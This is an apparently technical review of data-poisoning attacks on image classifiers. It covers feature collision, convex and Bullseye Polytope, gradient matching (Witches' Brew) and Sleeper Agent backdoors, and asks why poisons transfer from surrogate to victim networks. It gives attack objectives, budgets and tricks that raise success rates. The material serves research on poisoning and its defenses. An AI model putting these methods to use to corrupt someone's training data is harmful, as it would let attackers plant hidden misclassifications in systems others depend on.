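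They tested this on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and ImageNet, with 512 training examples, up to 85 of which the attacker replaced. For a small neural network that separated dogs from fish, the error under a weak fixed penalty rose to 12% when 16.6% of the data was poison. When the developer relearned the penalty, the error rose moderately and leveled off once about 10% of the data was poison. A strong fixed penalty kept the error stable but made it higher than necessary on clean data. Logistic regression showed the same pattern on all three datasets.

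The same group ran a larger test in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), with 5,000 training examples and up to 35% poison. They replaced the ImageNet pair with CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and frogs, and used networks for all three datasets. Relearning the penalty again limited the damage, more for the networks than for logistic regression. Relearning also worked with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, a kind of penalty that does not necessarily make training more stable. In the logistic regression tests, the learned penalty rose as the attacker added poison, then leveled off.

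These results contradict Xiao and colleagues' pessimism about regularization, but they support Demontis and colleagues' claim that stronger regularization protects a victim. Their main limitation is that the developer needs validation data the attacker hasn't touched. In the example above, if the validation data contained the same mix of ten clean points and one poison as the training data, the best penalty on that data would be zero and the error would again be 2.04. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary cross-validation has this problem, since it takes the validation examples from the poisoned training set. More trusted data isn't always better for the developer, because in these experiments the attacker also knows the trusted examples and uses them to design the poison. The method may also miss the strongest attack, since it finds only a local solution.

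The attackers in these experiments knew everything about the victim, so the results don't show how relearning affects transfer. But they complicate the advice to match the victim's regularization. Demontis and colleagues suggest that an attacker could estimate it with known techniques for stealing hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training. An estimate from an earlier, clean model would probably be too low, because the developer would choose a stronger penalty once the data contained poison, and that penalty would depend on the poison the attacker is still designing.

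### Neural networks are not immune

In 2019, Demontis and colleagues reported a common belief that neural networks resist availability poisoning because they can memorize bad examples without forgetting the rest. For some years, the available attacks did little to contradict this belief. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes attacks that alter training data so that it produces almost no gradient and teaches the network nothing. Such attacks can ruin a model only if they alter most of the data. In 2023, Lu, Kamath and Yu still considered attacks that corrupt a small part of the data relatively ineffective against modern networks. They also derived the minimum share of poisoned data an attacker needs to steer a model to certain chosen weights.

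In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) showed that a small share of poison can reduce a neural network to random guessing. Their method comes from distributed learning, in which many computers send gradients to a shared model and a malicious computer can send any gradient. A data poisoner can only supply images, so at every training step the attacker works out a harmful parameter gradient, searches for valid images that produce a similar one, and adds them to the batch. In the most effective version, the attacker estimates the average clean gradient from their own images, then shifts each entry by a multiple of its standard deviation.

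With 1% poison, this attack made training diverge in three of four runs of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The network had 1.6 million weights and was trained with stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method. When Bouaziz and colleagues trained the same network with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step, the attacks only slowed it down. Even with 20% poison, the most damaging attack reduced its best validation accuracy from 67.1% to 61.2%, though reaching that accuracy took 34 passes through the data instead of 4. The network could memorize as much in both cases, so its capacity can't explain the protection. Adam isn't a complete defense, because at higher shares of poison some of the attacks reduced a small vision transformer, another type of image network, to random guessing.

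The result refutes the belief that memorization makes neural networks immune, but only for an unusually powerful attacker. This attacker sees the victim's current weights at every training step and designs new poison for them, whereas an ordinary attacker prepares the poison once, before training. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the attack transfers, and they leave the use of a surrogate to future work. An attacker using a surrogate would have to design each batch of poison for weights that could differ from the victim's from the first step.

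## Gradient matching in deep networks trained from scratch

An attacker who must finish the poison before the victim's training starts can still imitate a harmful parameter gradient, as Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker does, but only at a surrogate's weights. Geiping and colleagues built Witches' Brew on this idea. Witches' Brew optimizes the poison for gradient alignment, which Demontis and colleagues had measured to explain which poisons transferred. The attack often succeeds against newly trained networks, including some with a different architecture. But its theory assumes that the alignment also holds in the victim, which an explanation of transfer would have to show.

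### The objective

Suppose an attacker wants a network to label a photograph of an otter "Labrador retriever". The simplest method would be to add the photograph to the training set with that label, so that every training step on it lowers the attacker's loss. A clean-label attacker can't mislabel images, but can slightly alter real pictures of Labradors so that training on them moves the weights in the same direction as training on the mislabeled otter would.

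Ideally, the poisons' average parameter gradient would equal the mislabeled target's at all the weights the victim passes through. Gradient lengths vary too much during training for that to be feasible. The attacker therefore matches only the direction, and only at one set of weights $\hat\theta$, taken from a surrogate trained on clean data and held fixed. The loss to minimize is

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta) = 1 - \frac{g_t^\top g_p}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}, \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_t, y_{\text{adv}};\hat\theta), \qquad g_p = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_i+\Delta_i, y_i;\hat\theta).$$

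The target gradient $g_t$ is the parameter gradient of the loss on the otter $x_t$ with the label "Labrador", and $g_p$ is the sum of the parameter gradients of the $P$ poisons. Each poison is a real Labrador picture $x_i$ plus a change $\Delta_i$ within the perturbation bound, and it keeps its correct label $y_i$. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between $g_t$ and $g_p$, so the loss is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposed.

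Because the loss uses the sum of the poison gradients, no single poison's gradient has to match the target gradient. If the target gradient is (1, 0), two poisons with gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2) each have a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with it, but their sum, (2, 0), points in exactly the same direction.

The attacker starts from small random changes and takes 250 optimization steps, trimming the changes to the bound after each one. The attacker repeats this from eight starting points and keeps the poisons with the lowest loss. The calculation requires only the poisons and one trained network, so an attacker can download a public ImageNet model instead of training one. Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet this way in less than four GPU hours, and estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU days. With a bound of 8 and a budget of 0.05%, the attack succeeded against 80% of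 newly trained ResNet-18s.

### Why matched gradients should poison the victim

Proposition 1 of Witches' Brew gives conditions under which ordinary training also lowers the attacker's loss. Let $L$ be the training loss over all the data, clean and poisoned, and let $L_{\text{adv}}$ be the loss on the target with the attacker's label. The victim takes steps $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha_k \nabla L(\theta_k)$. Suppose $L_{\text{adv}}$ has a lower limit and its gradient changes at a rate of at most $M$ as the weights move. If $\gamma_k$ is the angle between the two losses' parameter gradients, then $L_{\text{adv}}$ falls at step $k$ whenever

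$$\alpha_k M < \beta \cos\gamma_k\, \frac{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)\rVert}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta_k)\rVert}$$

for some fixed $\beta < 1$. The proposition as printed has the ratio of lengths upside down, but its proof gives this form. The proposition adds that if the cosine stays above some fixed positive number from some step onward, the gradient of $L_{\text{adv}}$ shrinks to zero.

The first claim follows from a standard bound on how much a smooth loss can change in one step:

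$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{k+1}) \le L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k) - \alpha_k \lVert\nabla L\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{adv}}\rVert \cos\gamma_k + \alpha_k^2 M \lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 .$$

The middle term is the attacker's gain from the shared direction, and the last term bounds how much curvature can reduce that gain. The gain is proportional to the step size and the bound to its square, so the attacker still benefits if the step is small enough. For example, if the cosine is 0.1 and the target gradient is five times as long as the training gradient, $\alpha_k M$ has to stay below $0.5\beta$.

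The proof of the second claim relies on the fact that a loss with a lower limit can't keep falling by a fixed amount. But it assumes that every step is about as large as the condition allows, and real steps can be much smaller. Suppose a model has one weight, with $L = \tfrac12\theta^2$ and $L_{\text{adv}} = \tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$. If training starts at $\theta = 1$ and $\alpha_k$ is 0.5, the weight halves at each step. The two gradients always point the same way, and the attacker's loss falls from 2 toward 0.5. Training converges to $\theta = 0$, where the gradient of the attacker's loss is still 1, and never reaches that loss's minimum at $\theta = -1$. Aligned gradients therefore move the victim toward the attacker's goal, but not necessarily far enough to change the target's label.

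Geiping and colleagues say the strongest assumption is that the poison and target gradients align at almost every training step. The attacker aligns them only at the weights from the end of clean training, while the victim starts from random weights and passes through many others. In support of the assumption, they point out that if the attacker could change the poisons without limit, each poison could become a copy of the target, and its gradient would match at any weights in any network. With a bound of 8 on the changes, the poisons still look like Labradors, and nothing guarantees a match at other weights or in other networks.

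The attack also differs from the proposition in a second way. The attacker aligns the gradient of the poisons alone, but the proposition concerns the gradient of the whole training set, which is usually at least 99% clean. Suppose the average clean image has a component of −0.1 along the target gradient, and the average poison has a component of +5. At a 1% budget, the total is $0.99 \times (-0.1) + 0.01 \times 5 = -0.049$, so training moves the target away from the attacker's label. If the poisons' gradients were four times as long, the total would be about +0.10. The attacker's loss $\mathcal{B}$ would be the same in both cases because it does not depend on the gradient's length.

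### Alignment over the course of training

To test whether the whole training gradient aligns with the target gradient, Geiping and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on clean data and another on poisoned data. For each pass through the data, they averaged the cosine between the target gradient and the parameter gradient of each batch. Early in training, the average was positive for both networks. It stayed positive throughout for the poisoned network but later turned negative for the clean one, which means that ordinary training was then raising the attacker's loss.

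They consider the sign of the alignment more important than its size, since a batch may contain one poison or none. At a 1% budget, a batch of 128 images contains 1.3 poisons on average. A positive average over a whole pass is a weaker condition than alignment at nearly every step, but the proposition's condition is sufficient rather than necessary. An attack can still succeed if some steps go in the wrong direction, as long as the others more than make up for them.

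Poisons can also overfit to the surrogate's clean-trained weights. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) used gradient matching for a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the training data. It averaged the target gradient over many patched images of one class instead of using a single target. The basic attack succeeded 34% of the time on new ResNet-18s, with a 1% budget and a bound of 16. Retraining the surrogate on the unfinished poisons four times during optimization raised this to 59%. Choosing images with large parameter gradients to poison raised it to 63% alone, and the two changes together raised it to 85%. Souri and colleagues found that these changes also improved the alignment between poison and target gradients during a victim's training, which supports the view that alignment along the victim's path matters.

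Although the objective allows the attack's effect to be spread across all the poisons, a few of them seem to produce most of it. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found that when the victim trained from scratch, the smallest subset of 500 gradient-matching poisons that was enough for the attack to succeed was about 8% of them, or 40 images. The gradients of these poisons grew more similar to the target's during training. They suggest that a small change can give an image the right gradient only if the loss changes sharply near that image, which is true of few images. If so, an attack could fail to transfer because the victim's loss is smoother around those few images, even if it resembles the surrogate's elsewhere.

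### Three kinds of alignment

Papers on transfer use "gradient alignment" for different comparisons, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

| Kind of alignment | What it compares | Measurements across models |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate with victim | The two models' input gradients at the same input, or their poison gradients | Many model types for evasion; only support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge classifiers for poisoning |
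| Poison with target | Their parameter gradients inside one model | None needed, since the attacker creates it on the surrogate |
| Persistence of poison–target alignment | The same pair of parameter gradients, computed again inside the victim | From one ResNet-18 to another, but not between architectures |

An attacker can compare two models' input gradients because both have one entry per pixel. Parameter gradients have one entry per weight, so the angle between a ResNet-18's and a VGG11's is undefined because the networks have different numbers of weights. A relationship between images can still carry over. If training on a poison lowers the attacker's loss on the target in one network, it may do so in another. A researcher can check this by computing the gradients of the poison's training loss and the attacker's loss in the second network.

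Geiping et al. suggest that alignment often transfers between weights and even between architectures, citing the evasion results of Demontis et al. among other work. But the evasion results show only that two models respond similarly to a change in one image, not that training on one image has the same effect on another image in both models.

Indirect evidence suggests that poisons might transfer between deep networks trained from scratch. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that when small and large models were trained on many data distributions, their losses on the same tasks were highly correlated. This held between models with 57 million and 760 million parameters, although the larger models used 175 times as much computation. The choice of data therefore affected both sizes similarly. However, these experiments changed the whole distribution, whereas a poison is a faint pattern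 optimized on one network and may depend on details that another network lacks. Poisons may also be less reliable outside image classification. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that Rosser and colleagues' poisons changed behavior reliably only in vision models.

### Transfer from a single surrogate

Without measurements of alignment between architectures, the best evidence of transfer is how often the attack succeeds. Geiping and colleagues built poisons on one ResNet-18 and tested them on Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, with a 1% budget, a bound of 8 and 100 trials per victim architecture. The attack succeeded on 45% of new ResNet-18s, 36% of MobileNet-V2s and 8% of VGG11s. None of four earlier attacks succeeded more than 4% of the time on any of these architectures.

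VGG11 isn't especially resistant to gradient matching, since adding VGG11s to a group of surrogates raised the attack's success rate against VGG11 victims to 35%. Similarly, Souri and colleagues' backdoor succeeded against 75% of VGG11s when the surrogate was also a VGG11, but 32% when the surrogate was a ResNet-18.

Geiping and colleagues also tested Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model on a user's data without revealing the model's design. They uploaded a poisoned version of ImageNet and had the service train five models. The attacker's label was among the top five predictions for the target in all five runs, but it was the top prediction, the usual measure of success, in only one. The test used a single target and a perturbation bound of 32, four times as large as in the benchmark. The test shows that a poison built on a public network can affect an unknown commercial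 model, but it is too small to estimate how often this happens.

Transfer also depends on which network is the surrogate and which is the victim. In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used a modified version of gradient matching to build poisons on each of four networks, then tested them on all four. The targets were photographs of cars, and the perturbation bound was 16. One of the networks, LeViT, has attention layers, which the other three lack.

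| Surrogate | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 | LeViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90% | 41% | 17% | 10% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 61% | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| VGG11 | 80% | 74% | 84% | 61% |
| LeViT | 33% | 14% | 57% | 82% |

Poisons from VGG11 worked on 80% of ResNet-18s, while those from ResNet-18 worked on only 17% of VGG11s. The alignment of the two models' input gradients is symmetric, so it alone can't explain this difference. Poison–target alignment can persist better in one direction than the other, because each surrogate produces different poisons.

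Chen and colleagues note that VGG11 lacks the residual connections, or shortcuts between layers, that ResNets have. But an architecture's family doesn't determine which way poisons transfer better. Huang and colleagues' MetaPoison showed the opposite pattern, with better transfer from a ResNet to a VGG network. The two studies used different attacks and networks of different depths, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result.

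### Direction and magnitude

Chen and colleagues modified the objective because matching gradient direction alone did not work well when a target's appearance varied. A real car looks different from each angle, and poisons built from one photograph succeeded mainly on views close to it. In their main experiments, they gave the attacker ten photographs of a car and measured success on the rest, about 90 per car.

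They argue that the length of the poisons' gradient matters because it determines how hard the poisons push against the clean data. A network already fits a correctly labeled Labrador picture well, so the picture's gradient is short. The mislabeled target's gradient is long because the network considers the label very unlikely. The original objective is satisfied when the short gradient points the right way. Chen and colleagues instead multiply it by the squared distance between the two gradients:

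$$\lVert g_p - g_t\rVert^2 \left(1 - \cos(g_p, g_t)\right),$$

where $g_p$ is now the average over the poisons rather than the sum. They prove that, to first order, if two sets of poisons have the same cosine with the target gradient, one small training step on the set that is closer in distance lowers the attacker's loss more. The advantage also extends to other photographs whose gradients are close to the target's.

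The modified objective raised success on the unseen photographs by an average of 19.5 percentage points across four architectures. The gain was largest for a small convolutional network, from 30% to 76%, and smaller for ResNet-18, from 82% to 90%. The attack probably works better because photographs of one car have similar gradients. When Geiping and colleagues attacked four unrelated images at once with a 1% budget, the success rate per image fell from 90% for a single image to 36%.

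Chen and colleagues also ran the standard benchmark, with one photograph per target and one ResNet-18 surrogate:

| What the attacker matches | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Distance | 19% | 7% | 30% |
| Product of both | 52% | 42% | 20% |

The product's advantage on ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 could be noise, since each rate has a standard error of about five points, but its gain on VGG11 is less likely to be. Matching distance alone gave the weakest attack on the surrogate's own architecture and the strongest on VGG11. An attacker who chose an objective by testing it on copies of the surrogate would therefore have picked a weaker one for VGG11.

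The best objective also depends on the network and the target. When Geiping and colleagues tried matching distance on a standard ResNet-18 with a bound of 16, success fell from 91% to 61%. Matching distance worked better only on ResNets with less than a quarter of the usual width. Retraining the surrogate, which helped Souri and colleagues' backdoor, reduced the product objective's success on the benchmark from 52% to 38%. Chen and colleagues don't explain this drop.

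### Easy and hard targets

All these success rates are averages over targets, and targets differ greatly in how easy they are to poison. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradient matching to try to give 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with eight new victims for each combination of image and label. The average success rate was 78.94%. The attack succeeded on all eight victims for 58.67% of the 900 combinations, but less than 40% of the time for 17.44% of them.

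Xu and colleagues could partly predict how hard a target would be to attack from clean training alone. They trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly across all epochs. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 plane images with the highest scores and 94% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. A larger poisoning budget did not remove the gap. In a smaller test, attacks on hard targets succeeded 64% of the time with a 1% budget and 73% with a 5% budget, while attacks on easy targets succeeded 70% of the time with a budget of just 0.1%.

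The score works best at the extremes. For 200 randomly chosen planes, the score's correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, and on TinyImageNet the score did not predict difficulty consistently. Xu and colleagues attribute the TinyImageNet result to underfitting, because the dataset has only 500 training images per class.

These differences make average transfer rates ambiguous. Suppose a poison moves every target 10 units toward the attacker's label in a network like the surrogate, but only 3 units in another architecture. Targets that need less than 3 units to change label will do so in both networks. If they make up 36% of the sample, the transfer rate will be 36%, even though the poison has lost most of its effect on every target. The rate would be the same if the poison kept its full effect on 36% of targets and lost it completely on the rest.

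Some attacks would succeed without any poison because the clean model already gives the target the attacker's label. This was true in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations that Xu and colleagues examined across all ten classes, a high share because they chose half of their images for being hard to classify. With random images, a clean ResNet-18 is wrong about 8% of the time, and a wrong prediction matches the attacker's label about one time in nine, so less than 1% of attacks would succeed without poison. That is too few to explain a transfer rate of 36%. The choice of targets also can't explain why MobileNet-V2 and VGG11 had such different rates, because the benchmark used the same 100 scenarios for both.

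Easy targets could still explain part of the success on MobileNet-V2 if the same images are easy to attack in both architectures. Xu and colleagues found the same kind of gap on VGG-13, where gradient matching succeeded on all of the easy targets but only 9% to 22% of the hard ones, depending on the label. But their attacker always knew the victim's architecture, so they did not test how difficulty affects transfer.

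Their second measure of difficulty could help separate the two explanations. It is the shortest step along the target gradient that makes a clean model give the target the attacker's label, and computing it doesn't require an attack. In eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, this distance was longer for the label that was hardest to induce than for the easiest. If poisons weaken evenly across targets in a new architecture, the attacks that still succeed should be those whose targets have short distances in the victim. If instead the alignment persists for some targets and not for others, distance should be a much weaker predictor of which attacks succeed.

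## The view that transfer needs a shared feature space

Before gradient matching, the main targeted attacks on deep networks manipulated features, the numbers that a network's last layer uses to classify an image. These attacks succeed only if the victim arranges the poisons and the target in feature space roughly as the surrogate does. This explains why they work on victims that share the surrogate's frozen extractor and mostly fail on others, but not why gradient matching succeeds on networks trained from scratch.

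### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced feature collision. Suppose an attacker wants a network to label a photograph of a fish, $x_t$, "dog". They take a real dog picture, $x_b$, and search for the image

$$x_p = \arg\min_x\; \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - x_b\rVert^2,$$

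where $\phi$ is the feature extractor. The first term pulls the image's features toward those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to the dog picture, so a person still labels it "dog", and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two.

If the victim freezes the same extractor, it trains only a last layer, which gives each image a score $s(x) = w^\top\phi(x) + b$ and answers "dog" when the score is positive. The poison's and the fish's scores can differ only slightly:

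$$|s(x_p) - s(x_t)| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x_p)-\phi(x_t)\rVert .$$

If $w$ has length 2 and the features are 0.1 apart, the scores differ by at most 0.2. Once training has raised the poison's score to 1, the fish's score is at least 0.8, so the victim labels the fish "dog".

The attack works only if the victim fits the poison. In Shafahi and colleagues' main experiment, the last layer had more weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit them all. The feature extractor was InceptionV3, a public ImageNet network. All 1,099 attacks succeeded with a single poison each, compared with 57% for Koh and Liang's earlier attack on the same task. The boundary between dogs and fish rotated by 23 degrees on average, but accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

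The attacker didn't know the last layer's starting weights or the rest of the training data, but didn't need to, because the weights that determine the features were set beforehand and frozen during training.

### Why a collision may not carry over

An extractor turns an image into fewer numbers than the image has pixels, so many different images have nearly the same features. The extractor's weights determine which images these are. Suppose images have two pixels, the surrogate's only feature is their sum, and the victim's is the first pixel minus the second. A poison (3, 1) and a target (1, 3) both have the feature 4 in the surrogate, but in the victim their features are 2 and −2.

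Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, make the same point about real networks. Two images that are close in one network's feature space may not be close in another's. They argue that feature spaces must differ even among networks trained for the same task, because the networks differ in accuracy even though each has only a linear layer on top of its features.

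In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) tested the CIFAR-10 poisons from Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark on new victims. In the benchmark, Bullseye Polytope had succeeded 85% of the time on victims that used the surrogate's own frozen ResNet-18. The success rate fell to 10% on a frozen ResNet-18 with different weights. It was 6% to 9% on four other architectures, a difference too small to detect with 100 trials. Changing the weights therefore caused nearly all of the drop, even when the architecture changed too.

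### The convex polytope condition

Zhu and colleagues looked for an arrangement of poisons that would survive such differences. They asked when a set of poisons forces a linear classifier to mislabel the target, and proved that two statements are equivalent:

1. Every linear classifier that gives all the poisons a certain label also gives the target that label.
2. The target's features are a convex combination of the poisons' features, which means a weighted average whose weights are never negative and add up to 1:

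$$\phi(x_t) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\,\phi(x_p^{(j)}), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j = 1 .$$

All such averages together form a convex polytope with poisons at its corners. With three poisons, it is a triangle.

The second statement implies the first because a linear classifier's boundaries are flat. If it labels two points "dog", it gives the same label to every point on the line between them, and therefore to every weighted average of the poisons. The converse holds because a flat boundary can separate the poisons from any target outside the polytope. This boundary lies halfway between the target and the nearest point of the polytope, at right angles to the line joining them. At least one linear classifier therefore labels the poisons "dog" and the target something else.

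For example, suppose three poisons have features (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 6), and consider three possible targets:

| Target's features | Distance to the nearest poison | Position | Shift needed to leave the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 3.6 | Center of the triangle | About 1.8 |
| (3, 0) | 3.0 | On an edge | Any shift downward |
| (3, −1) | 3.2 | Outside | Already outside |

The target at (3, −1) is closer to a poison than the target at (3, 2) is, but a classifier with its boundary at the horizontal line y = −0.5 separates it from all three poisons. No straight line can separate (3, 2) from them. Feature collision aims to place a poison close to the target. Unless the two coincide exactly, that closeness is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent a straight line from separating the target from the poisons.

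The condition also tolerates more mismatch between networks. Suppose the victim mislabels any target within 1 unit of a poison or of the polytope. If the attacker puts all the poisons at one point, the attack works only if the target lands within 1 unit of that point, an area of about 3. If the poisons form the triangle above, the target can land anywhere in the triangle or within 1 unit of it, an area of about 41.

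Schwarzschild and colleagues' results are consistent with this greater tolerance. When they mirrored the target image after the attacker built the poisons, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7%, while convex polytope's fell from 88% to 40%. The comparison isn't exact, because they tested feature collision on an AlexNet variant with every layer retrained and convex polytope on a ResNet-18 with only the last layer trained.

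In practice, the attacker can aim for this condition but can't guarantee it. Five poisons span at most four dimensions of a feature space that has hundreds, so even a small mismatch between networks will usually move the target off the polytope. Zhu and colleagues therefore minimize the target's distance from the polytope, summed over many surrogates, and let the weights $c_j$ differ between surrogates. The victim must also give the poisons their intended label. In one of Aghakhani and colleagues' tests with five poisons, the victims gave only 84% of the poisons that label.

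### Moving the target to the center

Convex polytope's loss reaches zero as soon as the target touches the polytope, so the attacker has no reason to move it further in. Aghakhani and colleagues found that the target tends to stay near the boundary, like the target at (3, 0), where a slight shift in the victim's feature space puts it outside. Their attack, Bullseye Polytope, fixes every weight at $1/k$, so the loss is zero only when the target is at the poisons' average:

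$$\min_{\{x_p^{(j)}\}}\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\lVert \phi_i(x_t) - \tfrac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi_i(x_p^{(j)})\big\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi_i(x_t)\rVert^2},$$

where $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$ are the surrogates' extractors. Each poison also has to stay within the perturbation bound.

The Bullseye loss can be zero without any poison colliding with the target. In the triangle example, it is zero for the target at (3, 2), although the poisons are about 4 units away. Feature collision would keep pulling all three toward the target. Zhu and colleagues observed that this pull often leaves visible traces of the target in the poisoned images, such as the tail of a fish.

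Aghakhani and colleagues checked whether the improvement came from centering the target or just from fixing the weights in advance. They tried nine other sets of fixed weights and found that more even weights generally worked better, especially on architectures not included among the surrogates. Fixing the weights also reduced the time needed to build five poisons with 4,000 optimization steps to 47 minutes, compared with almost 17 hours for convex polytope.

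### Results on frozen extractors

Zhu and colleagues tested their attack, convex polytope, on eight network architectures trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 50 frog targets, they built five poisoned ship images, using 18 surrogates from six of the architectures and a perturbation bound of 25.5. They froze each victim's own feature extractor and trained a last layer on 500 images. Feature collision succeeded at most half the time on every architecture, while convex polytope succeeded roughly half the time or more on most. When Aghakhani and colleagues repeated the experiment, a version of Bullseye Polytope that averages each surrogate's features over three random variations beat convex polytope by 7.44 percentage points on average.

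A nearest-neighbor defense tested against these attacks removes a training image if its nearest neighbor in the victim's feature space has a different label. It reportedly removed about 7% of the clean images, 64% of the Bullseye poisons and 86% of the convex polytope poisons. Most poisons had therefore moved next to images of other classes, even though the attacker had never seen the victims' weights. This is direct evidence that separately trained networks share some of their feature geometry.

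But such a move isn't enough for the attack to succeed. Without the defense, Bullseye succeeded 42.5% of the time and convex polytope 37.25%, even though more of the convex polytope poisons had moved. Aghakhani and colleagues found that attacks usually failed because clean images of the target's true class lay close to the target and outweighed the poisons. Doubling the number of poisons raised Bullseye's success rate to 58%, but raising the perturbation bound from about 13 to 77 made almost no difference.

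The shared geometry also depends on shared training data. When the surrogates and the victims' extractors shared no training images, both attacks succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time, and centering the target hardly helped.

The polytope's advantage over plain collision may be limited to small numbers of poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues built both attacks on several surrogate architectures and tested them on frozen extractors that the attacker hadn't seen:

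| Poisons among 2,500 training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.5% | 22% |
| 100 | 33% | 28% |
| 250 | 69% | 37% |

With 250 poisons, the attacker alters every image in one class, which is rarely realistic. But the result shows that a looser condition isn't always better. One possible reason is that the convex polytope attack can satisfy its condition by giving most of the weight to a few poisons, as Aghakhani and colleagues observed even with five poisons. The rest then contribute little, whereas feature collision pulls every poison toward the target.

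An attack can fail even when the attacker knows the victim's feature extractor. Xu and colleagues attacked victim models that classified CIFAR-10 images using a frozen ResNet-18, which was trained on CIFAR-100 and known to the attacker. As in their tests of gradient matching, they compared the targets that clean networks classified most and least consistently.

| Attack | Consistently classified targets | Inconsistently classified targets |
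|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |

The surrogate and victim had the same feature space in all of these attacks, so a mismatch can't explain the failures. Feature collision did far worse here than in Shafahi and colleagues' experiment, where it always succeeded. The larger images in that experiment may have helped by giving the attacker many more pixels to alter.

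### When the victim retrains the extractor

Shafahi and colleagues also attacked a small AlexNet variant in which training started from pretrained weights and updated every layer. A single poison failed, although its features had matched the target's before retraining. Retraining changed the early layers so that the poison's features returned to those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. The boundary in the last layer hardly moved.

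The collision depended on a flaw in the extractor that gave two different-looking images the same features. The poison was correctly labeled, so training on it corrected the flaw. The attacker's and victim's objectives therefore conflict when the extractor can change, but not when it is frozen.

Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into 50 different poisons at 30% opacity to make the images harder to separate. This raised the success rate to about 60% for one pair of classes. The boundary still barely moved, but the target's features moved with the poisons into the wrong class. The poisons worked by changing the feature space, so a match in the original space can't be the whole explanation.

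Zhu and colleagues met the same problem when their victim models retrained all layers. Poisons that surrounded the target only in the last layer's feature space almost never worked. Applying the polytope condition at several depths of each surrogate at once raised the success rate above 60% on every architecture among the surrogates, but the attack still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, which differed most from them.

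Centering the target helped more here than with frozen extractors. Bullseye Polytope beat convex polytope by 18.25 percentage points on average, and by 26.75 points with the averaging over random variations. These margins may overstate its advantage, because Aghakhani and colleagues stopped both attacks after 1,500 steps, and convex polytope converges more slowly. The victims also started from trained weights and used a low learning rate, so their feature spaces changed only slightly.

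A victim that trains from scratch never has the surrogate's features to begin with. Geiping and colleagues compared the attacks on such victims by changing only the attacker's objective within their own framework, with a 1% budget and one surrogate:

| Objective | Six-layer ConvNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |

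Each figure comes from 80 victims, so feature collision worked on one ResNet-18 victim and Bullseye Polytope on three. On the ConvNet, which has five convolutional layers and one linear layer, the gap between Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching is within the margin of error.

Depth is a plausible explanation. A deeper network has more layers that can learn to separate the poisons from the target, as the early layers of Shafahi and colleagues' network did. A shallow network has fewer, so images with similar features in one trained copy are more likely to have similar features in another. Zhu and colleagues' last-layer attack fits this explanation. It worked best on ResNet18, even though that network wasn't among the surrogates, and never worked on ResNet50, a deeper network that the surrogates included.

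But Geiping and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate depth. They allowed changes of up to 32 per pixel on the ConvNet and only 16 on the ResNet-18, and the two networks also differ in design and learning rate. Results from TinyImageNet are harder to explain by depth. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 44% of VGG16s trained from scratch, compared with 32% for gradient matching. With 25 trials each, that difference could be due to chance, but an attack on features can clearly succeed against a network with 16 layers.

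Xu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded about 62% of the time on VGG-16s trained from scratch, and gradient matching about 67%. On CIFAR-10, with the slightly shallower VGG-13, Bullseye Polytope almost never worked except on the targets that clean networks classified least consistently. The attacker altered about a tenth of one class in both cases, so the share of poisoned images doesn't explain the difference. The number of clean images might explain it, since TinyImageNet has 500 per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000. With fewer examples, a network may not learn features that separate the poisons from the target.

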